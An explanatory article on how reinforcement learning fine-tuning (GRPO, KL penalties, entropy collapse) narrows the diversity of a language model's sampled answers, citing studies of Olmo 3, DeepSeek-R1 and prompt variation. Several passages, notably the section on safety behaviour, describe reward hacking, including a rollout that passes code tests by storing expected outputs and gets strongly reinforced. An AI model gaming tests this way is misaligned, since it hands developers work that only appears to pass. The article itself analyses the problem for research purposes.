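# Diversity of sampled outputs in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models, and its effects on safety

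## How does reinforcement learning use a language model's sampled answers?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes several answers to the same task, a scoring procedure rates each one, and an optimisation algorithm changes the model so that the better-rated answers become more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, moving the model towards the correct ones, and repeating on the same questions. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics and programming, and to make them helpful and unwilling to assist with harm. In its basic form, the method has no outside source of good answers. It cannot reinforce an answer that the model never samples, so the variety of the samples limits what the model can learn.

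### Tokens, prompts and the policy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same question can lead to many different answers.

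The sampling temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by sampling at temperature 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and at 0.7 in the second, where higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

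The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training, including any reasoning before the final result.

The prompt is everything the model reads before it starts writing. Chat models receive it in labelled parts. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, another chapter of Lambert's book, lists the three traditional labels: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for standing instructions that come first and that the user normally does not see. These instructions, called the system prompt, might give today's date or tell the model to talk like a pirate. Developers may also put every training question inside fixed wording, called a prompt template. For R1-Zero, an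 experimental sibling of R1, DeepSeek used a single template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, each in its own tags. Changing the system prompt or template changes the distribution over answers, so some developers vary the wording to get more varied answers from the model.

Most models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. In SFT, a model learns to imitate example answers from people or other models. A model trained only on internet text may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a list of similar questions; after SFT it answers "Paris". In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it samples itself. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

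### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

A rollout's score is called its reward. Some qualities, such as the clarity and helpfulness of an explanation of opportunity cost, have no answer key. To score them, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on judgements of earlier answers. When people make the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DeepSeek used another of its language models to compare 66,000 pairs of answers, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on those comparisons. It trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

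For other tasks, a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such tasks. For example, if the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it must put its result in an agreed format, and the program compares that result with 77. If the model is asked to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and tests whether the tenth number is 55.

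A reward model only approximates what its developers want, so a policy in training can find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned rewards for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Lambert considers checks on mathematics and code robust enough that most developers need no learned reward there. These checks can still have gaps. For example, a "Fibonacci function" that only stores the few values in the test would pass.

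### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, describes as the most common algorithm for training reasoning models. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each rollout's score with the average score of a group of rollouts for the same question. One step with a group of eight rollouts, two of them correct, goes as follows.

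1. **Sample.** The model writes eight rollouts for the question. Group sizes differ widely: *DeepSeekMath* used 64, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and the open model Olmo 3 used eight for each of 64 questions at a time.
2. **Score.** The checking program gives 1 to each correct rollout and 0 to each wrong one.
3. **Subtract the group mean.** The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for a correct rollout and −0.25 for a wrong one.
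4. **Divide by the standard deviation.** For these eight scores it is about 0.43, so each correct rollout ends up with about +1.73 and each wrong one with about −0.58.
5. **Update the weights.** The optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the tokens of positive rollouts more probable and those of negative rollouts less probable, in proportion to these values.

The result of the fourth step is the advantage. For rollout *i* in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the formula is

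Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so an unnecessary paragraph in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive line. The advantages in a group add up to zero. In the example, the two advantages of 1.73 cancel the six of −0.58. A rollout is therefore reinforced only if its reward is above the group's average, however good or bad it is in absolute terms.

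*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct rollout's advantage equals the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones. A single success in eight gets +2.65, while four successes get +1 each. The paper objects that a rare success may be luck, which training then reinforces heavily. Some variants, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), omit the division by the standard deviation. That paper does so because the advantage of a rare success otherwise grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero. Without the division, the single success in eight gets 0.875. Lambert points to a drawback of omitting it, since the few successes on the hardest questions can be the most valuable thing the model has produced. A program that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a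 new insight, so under either formula both would get the same advantage.

Two mechanisms can limit the size of an update. GRPO clips the change in an answer's probability, so that moving it beyond a set ratio of its old value brings no further gain in the training objective. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty is a term in the objective that penalises moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Lambert describes it as a guard against repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematics with absurd results. *DeepSeekMath* weighted the penalty at 0.04, while DeepSeek-R1 weighted it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Later developers have often dropped the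 penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained without it, and Wolfe's explanation is that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Without the penalty, no term in the objective protects habits that the reward does not score. Even then, training a model on its own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting point, as Lambert reports from work by Shenfeld and colleagues.

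### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so each rollout has an advantage of zero and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ.

This happens often on hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, the chance that eight independent rollouts all fail is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so only about 34% of groups contain a correct answer to reinforce. The table gives the chance of at least one correct rollout for other success rates and the group sizes above.

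| Success rate on the question | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

Larger groups help, but every rollout takes computing time, and no group is large enough if the model's success rate on a question is zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls questions with success rates at or near zero the dead zone. On its hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems, even with 16 attempts at each. Many developers filter their questions in advance. The publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's book gives the usual target as questions that the starting model solves about 20–80% of the time.

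The share of groups that give no training signal depends on the model and the questions. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four rollouts while training a Qwen model with nine billion weights on school mathematics. Every rollout was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 14.5%, so more than two-thirds of the groups gave no training signal. If the model had solved every question at its average rate of about 25%, the figure would have been 32%. It was higher because the model nearly always solved some questions and nearly always failed others. After 200 steps, accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%. Groups of eight brought it to 81.7%, but they also doubled the number of rollouts per question. Accuracy reached 73.8% without adding rollouts when every correct rollout in a group of four received +1 and every wrong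 one −1, regardless of how the others scored. The model could therefore evidently learn the task, and the lost signal had held it back.

The problem also occurs with agents, which act over many steps. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the rollouts in the training batches had zero advantage with groups of eight. These rollouts wasted computation and also diluted the signal from the rest, because the algorithm averages over the whole batch. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of questions with no correct rollout and the model's performance. That is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a worse model fails more questions anyway.

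*RePO* (2025) states that groups with identical rewards become more common when the policy produces less diverse outputs. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one approach to a question will be right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. If it keeps some probability on alternatives, it may occasionally succeed, and the next update can build on that success. Training tends to reduce the probability of these alternatives, a narrowing known as entropy collapse.

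Variety in the text alone is not enough, though, because GRPO only uses differences in reward. Eight answers that take completely different routes all score 0 if they are wrong and all score 1 if they are correct.

### Safety behaviour, and what can vary

"Safety behaviour" here means refusing requests for help with serious harm, and doing tasks without cheating or deceiving anyone. The arithmetic above applies to both. Suppose a training prompt asks for a weapon recipe, and a safety reward model scores each answer as either safe or unsafe. If the model refuses in seven of eight rollouts and complies in one, the compliant rollout gets −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from complying. If it refuses in all eight, the group provides no training signal. Now suppose that seven honest attempts at a programming task fail, and one rollout passes by storing the expected test results. That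 rollout gets +2.65, which pushes the model strongly towards cheating. More diverse sampling makes a group more likely to contain a clever solution, and for the same reason more likely to contain a clever cheat.

"Diversity" in this kind of training can refer to the questions, the instructions around them, or the sampled answers. A developer can vary the questions by adding geometry to algebra or harmful requests to harmless ones. The instructions, which are the system prompt and the template, can change while the question stays the same. The sampled answers can differ even when the question and instructions are fixed, because the model draws its tokens at random. A training set of 100,000 varied questions can still yield a group of eight nearly identical answers to each question. GRPO compares each answer only with others in the same group, so variety across questions does not make up for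 the lack of variety within each group.

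## How much variety does training remove, and why?

Fine-tuning usually makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. How much variety it removes depends on the measure, because answers can differ in wording, in meaning, or only in whether they are correct. The loss also varies by training stage. In the Olmo 3 family, whose developers published the model after every stage, most of the loss came before reinforcement learning.

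### Measuring variety

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?" four times:

- "Pair 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on. Ten pairs of 21 make 210."
- "Matching the smallest with the largest always gives 21. We can do this ten times, so the total is 210."
- "210, since the twenty numbers split into ten couples, each worth 21."
- "Take the two ends, then move inwards. Every step adds 21, and after ten steps nothing is left, which gives 210."

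The wording differs each time, but the method is always the same. Adding the numbers one by one would be a different method.

N-gram measures count distinct runs of n words or tokens. The four answers share almost no run of three words, so an n-gram measure rates them as very diverse. Longer answers also contain more distinct n-grams. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) corrects for length by dividing the count by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce.

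Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of choices, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, averaged H over all tokens in the sampled answers to a batch of training questions. Tracking this average takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities. But the average doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in approach, since a choice between "pair" and "match" can add as much entropy as a choice between two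 methods.

Mean embedding distance is meant to capture semantic diversity, that is, differences in meaning. A second network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For K answers with embeddings e₁ to e_K, the measure is

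D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs)

The four sums above would score close to 0. But a set with two different methods might not score much higher, because embeddings also reflect the topic, and every answer is about adding the same numbers. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the answers use the same method.

The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues of the K-by-K table of cosines divided by K. These eigenvalues add up to 1, and the calculation is the same as for the effective number of token choices. A perfect embedding would give a cosine of 1 to pairs of answers that use the same method and 0 to all other pairs. Four wordings of one method would then score 1, two methods used twice each would score 2, and three answers using one method plus a fourth using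 another would score about 1.75. With real embeddings, the Vendi score has the same weaknesses as mean embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a question, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The unbiased estimate is

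pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 16 answers, four of them correct, and k = 4, it is 495/1,820, so pass@4 is about 73%. A tempting shortcut is to treat 4/16 as the true success rate and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 68%. On average, this shortcut gives too low a figure.

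Some narrowing shows up in pass@k but not in average accuracy. For example, one model might always solve question A and never solve question B, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 50% and the second has a pass@8 of 99.6%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that RLVR often lowers pass@k while raising pass@1, which they describe as a central paradox of RLVR. Training would have this effect if it made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve and took away its occasional successes on others. However, pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. The four pairing answers score 100% at every k, as would four correct answers that used four different methods.

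### The best policy under a KL penalty

A simple explanation for the loss of variety would be that the training objective rewards it. Whether it does can be worked out exactly for an objective with a KL penalty, which is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

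Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y, R(y) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training to the optimum would thus multiply each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescale. For example, let β be 0.2, and let the reference model use two correct methods and one wrong one:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Multiplier | Probability after |
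|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A | 0.6 | 1 | 148.4 | 0.67 |
| Correct, method B | 0.3 | 1 | 148.4 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The wrong answer nearly disappears, but method A remains exactly twice as likely as method B. The effective number of answers falls from about 2.5 to 1.9, entirely because the wrong answer is now rare. A smaller β would make it rarer still and leave A twice as likely as B.

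GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, the optimum itself concentrates on a single mode (one cluster of similar answers).

When correct answers all earn the same reward, as in most RLVR, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for those answers, whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, and about 92% of groups of eight correct answers would contain only the common method.

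A weak penalty turns a small difference in reward into an enormous difference in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their probability ratio under the optimal policy is exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight of the penalty. With ΔR = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the weight DeepSeek-R1 used, the ratio is more than 10⁴³. If a reward model scored two such essays at 0.8 and 0.9, the optimal policy would in practice never write the first one, even though both are good. Two answers with different rewards are equally likely at only one value of β. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has reward 0.75, a rarer one has reward 1, and they are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. The common answer is more likely when β is higher, and the rarer one when it is lower.

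Some researchers have hoped to avoid this by using the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models in the penalty and is reputed to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the swap changes the formula for the optimum, but the odds between equally rewarded answers remain the same as in the reference model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same exponential formula but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in a group of eight samples. GX-Chen and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability, is more relevant to a method that can only reinforce sampled answers.

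Without the KL penalty, the objective rewards all correct methods equally. A policy that uses method A two-thirds of the time and other correct methods the rest of the time earns the same average reward as one that always uses A. The mix of methods the policy ends up with therefore depends on the course of training. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure if carefully tuned.

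### Why real training narrows correct answers too

The two-to-one odds in the example hold only at the optimum, and training approaches it in small steps, each based on a few samples. Common answers gain an advantage during this process, even when every correct answer earns the same reward.

A model computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for each option, Cui and colleagues show that one step of a basic policy-gradient method changes the logit by

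η · π(a) · A(a)

where η is the learning rate, π(a) the option's probability and A(a) its advantage. In the example above, the average reward is 0.9, so both correct methods have an advantage of 0.1 if the advantage is simply the reward minus the average. With η = 1, method A's logit rises by 0.06 and method B's by only 0.03, because A appears in twice as many rollouts and so receives twice as much reinforcement. The odds between them grow from 2 to about 2.06 in a single step. If each logit moved by the advantage alone, as it does under a variant called natural policy gradient, the odds would stay at 2. A strong KL penalty would also pull the odds back towards the reference model, but developers now often set it very low or leave it out.

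Chance adds to this, because a group of eight has about a 6% chance of missing method B entirely and a far higher chance of missing a rarer method. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when an update raises one token's probability, all the other tokens lose probability in the same proportion, including those that would have led to a correct answer but did not appear in the group. A rare method can recover if it appears and succeeds in a later group, but the rarer it becomes, the longer that takes. The reward also does not favor restoring a second method once the first one works reliably.

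### The covariance account of entropy collapse

Cui and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for the change in entropy at each training step:

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

The covariance is positive when options that are already likely also tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls. Entropy rises if unlikely options turn out better than expected.

According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, rewarding a single token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. If the three answers in the example were three possible tokens, H would be about 0.90 and the threshold about 0.41. Rewarding option A, at 0.6, would narrow the distribution, while rewarding option B, at 0.3, would widen it. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to reduce entropy,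 but in practice it does because a competent model mostly succeeds with tokens it already gave a high probability.

Entropy can fall quickly during training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models (models without any fine-tuning) on mathematics and code. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. By default, they were trained without a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then continued towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

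Performance on test questions, R, followed the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where H is entropy and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Cui and colleagues infer that models gain reward by losing entropy, and that performance reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy falls to zero. They caution that the relationship may not be universal, since other training set-ups have shown different patterns.

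*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy at the level of individual tokens. In a seven-billion-weight mathematics model, entropy started at about 0.25, fell steeply within 50 steps of GRPO, and soon approached zero. An entropy of 0.25 corresponds to about 1.3 effective choices per token, so the model was already fairly certain of most tokens before training. The updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it.

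The same experiment shows that GRPO's clipping removes some variety but cannot be the main cause of the loss. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.72, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Xu and colleagues found that tokens which hit the upper limit tended to be the ones that would have raised entropy. But entropy collapsed in much the same way when they made only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect because the policy is still the one that produced the samples. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that many policy-gradient algorithms reduce entropy as a natural part of training.

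Studies disagree about how well the covariance formula predicts real training. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves in a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, and that the covariance stayed positive throughout. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two. The optimiser may be the cause, according to the paper, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while developers use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight.

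*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) again found a close match between predicted and measured changes in entropy. A covariance approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of about 13% in the size of the change. Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the intervals. Entropy fluctuates a lot from step to step, and comparing checkpoints further apart would average out much of that noise. The paper also used only runs that had not failed. The formula seems to explain why entropy falls over a run, but seems less reliable for predicting the change at any single step.

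### Which stage removes the variety?

All of these experiments concern reinforcement learning, but most models have been through other fine-tuning before it starts. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with about seven billion weights. One of them is the base model. The others belong to three lines that descend from it:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) went through SFT on about 2.3 million answers with written reasoning. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, produced these answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The last stage was a form of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
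- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) started from the Think model after SFT. It had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources, and then its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** (six models) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different models trained for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

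The 15 test tasks included school mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They removed any reasoning before comparing the answers, so the results describe variety in the final answers, not in the reasoning. The table shows how each stage changed the mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's value.

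| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came in SFT. Instruct lost variety in two large steps and ended slightly lower than Think. Reinforcement learning changed the average by no more than five points in either line, and it slightly increased variety in Think.

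The figure of −38 for Instruct needs care because that line started from a model that had already lost 62%. Its second round of SFT restored part of the loss, a median of 40% across the tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in Think to the small number of teachers, since a model that imitates two similar models learns a narrow range of answers. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether they contain reasoning, so an experiment that changed only the number of teachers would be a better test.

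The answers lost variety in meaning, not in wording. On a story-writing task, the n-gram measure for Think rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Like the four answers about pairing numbers, the stories became more varied in language but more similar in content. Across all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final Think model's 16 answers amounted to only 1.3 effective answers.

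Answers to questions about values and common misconceptions lost some of the most diversity. On PRISM, which contains contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to compare pairs of answers, and found that Think's PRISM answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether these contradictions represented different viewpoints or inconsistency.

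When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, without written reasoning, diversity barely changed on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a programming test. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning recovers diversity on no task. The second claim conflicts with their own results on summaries of Reddit posts, where the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of bad answers.

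### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied answers, and few people would object to that. To check whether variety also falls among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. If the second distance also falls, the model is giving a narrower range of correct answers.

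The split varied greatly by task. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as length limits that a program can check, 83% of the loss of diversity came from narrowing among correct answers. The share was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10% on HumanEval. These percentages depend on how they are calculated. On MBPP, the distance between answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model for all answers, and from 0.196 to 0.064 for correct ones. Dividing the second fall by the first gives about 65%, not 38%. The same calculation gives about 95% for IFEval, so its share is still larger than MBPP's.

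Correct answers often had little variety even before training. On GSM8K, the base model solved a problem in about half its attempts, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7. Think succeeded in about 15 of 16 attempts, and its correct answers had a score of 1.3. Training mainly made success more reliable, since both models found at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on about 95% of the problems.

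Losing the alternatives still made voting across samples less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since Think had little room to improve. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off allow a fairer comparison, because each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

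### How much of the loss is due to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is often not the main cause of the loss of variety in models that go through SFT and DPO first. The exponential formula suggests why these earlier stages matter so much even with a KL penalty. The reference model is normally the one that SFT and DPO produced, and the optimum keeps that model's odds between equally rewarded answers. Olmo 3 had no KL penalty in its last stage, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this allowed Think to recover some answers that earlier training had suppressed.

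On GSM8K, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct, almost as much as the 39% that was missing after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference from Think to the starting point, since Think had already lost most of its diversity before reinforcement learning began. The type of reward also mattered. Among the RL-Zero models, training on instruction following preserved 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while training on code preserved 88%.

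The 93% average for RL-Zero is also less reassuring than it looks because it combines large changes in both directions. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, three of the six models fell to roughly half the base model's embedding distance, while on a task that involved predicting the output of programs, one model doubled it. More importantly, most of these models had not improved much, solving 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes a model's accuracy may also have little effect on its diversity.

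After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6%. Its answers as a whole remained about as diverse as the base model's, but its correct answers were slightly less diverse than those of the final Instruct model, which had been through every training stage (an embedding distance of 0.071 versus 0.091). One model on one task is not conclusive, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning alone can produce a narrow set of correct answers once it works well.

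This would fit the results of Cui and colleagues, who also trained base models directly and saw entropy fall almost to zero. However, they measured token probabilities on training questions, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of finished answers. A model can be nearly certain of most tokens and still reach different answers through a few uncertain ones, so the results of Karouzos and colleagues do not show whether token entropy also collapsed in RL-Zero.

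The state of the model at the start of reinforcement learning matters as much as what the algorithm does next. When Think entered its last stage, 16 answers to a GSM8K problem already had a Vendi score of 1.3, so the answers in a group of eight would have differed little in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT data from more than one or two teacher models, although they expect this to slow the loss of variety more than prevent it.

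## What does varying the system prompt do to the sampled answers?

Changing the system prompt, the template or the wording of the question makes a trained model's answers to open-ended tasks more varied, partly because the model gives its most common answer less often. During reinforcement learning, the effect also depends on which rollouts the algorithm compares with each other and which prompt it uses when it updates the model.

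### Prompts without training

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the narrowing lies in a model's weights. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), also called for solutions in training, after the sampling method min-p failed to make models' answers much less alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), object that one method's failure is no evidence about the others. They add that min-p's developers never had good evidence that it increases diversity.

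Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt instead. Their standard request was "Write a metaphor about time", which they repeated with 11 other topics, such as love and food. Fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote 50 answers per topic to this request and to each of five rewordings. One rewording only added the word "creative". Another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

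All five rewordings raised most measures of diversity. The poet prompt raised effective rank the most, from an average of 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model's answers, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for the answers of all 15 models together. Effective rank works like the Vendi score, except that it first subtracts the average embedding, which removes whatever all the answers share.

Small variations in many directions can produce a high effective rank, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model sort the answers by their central idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the sortable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of unsortable answers rose from 20% to 39–45%. The study did not test quality, so those answers could be original metaphors or muddled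 ones.

The models still produced some alternatives. Of 750 answers to the standard request about time, 80.5% compared time to a river, but some compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Many of the rarer comparisons came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. A prompt can make such alternatives more likely because they still have some probability.

Each rewording in this study replaced the standard request for all 50 answers. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, instead used several prompts for the same task and combined the answers. The prompts gave a Gemma model with 31 billion weights short descriptions of different people, called personas. In one condition, the personas were drawn at random from an existing collection. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote personas to make them less alike, and an algorithm then picked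 five that were very different from one another.

On a set of open-ended requests called Infinity-Chat, 50 answers without a persona had a Vendi score of 1.4. Random personas raised it to 2.2 and the rewritten ones to 2.8. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.946 without a persona to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with rewritten ones. When the task was to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, the rewritten personas increased the spread of the answers by 79%, while a rating of the answers' usefulness fell from 4.30 to about 4.08. The random personas increased the spread by only 9%.

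Most of the added variety on Infinity-Chat seems to have come from differences between personas. Answers under different personas were 0.126 further apart than answers under the same one. If that figure uses the cosine scale and the answers were divided evenly among five personas, two answers were about 0.10 apart under the same persona and about 0.23 apart under different ones. Without a persona, the distance was about 0.05. If every rollout in a GRPO group had the same persona, the distance between them would therefore rise only from about 0.05 to about 0.10.

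These results count against the claim that only training can increase diversity. They do not show that prompts restore the diversity that training removed, because neither study compared its models with their base models. Both studies also used tasks without a single correct answer, such as finding unusual uses for a tin can, so personas may not help a model find different ways to solve an equation.

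### Three ways to use several prompts in training

A training run can combine prompts in three ways:

- One prompt per group: the software picks a prompt for each question, and all rollouts in the group share it. Other groups in the same batch have other prompts.
- Several prompts per question: the model answers the same question under, say, three system prompts. Each answer then updates the model under the prompt that produced it.
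- Sampling under one prompt and updating under another: the model answers with a hint in view, for example, and the update changes how likely it is to give that answer without the hint.

GRPO needs no changes if all the rollouts in a group share one system prompt. But if one template always leads to algebra and another to a diagram, the batch contains both methods while each group contains only one, so GRPO never compares them on the same question. Rollouts within a group become more varied only if their shared prompt encourages variety.

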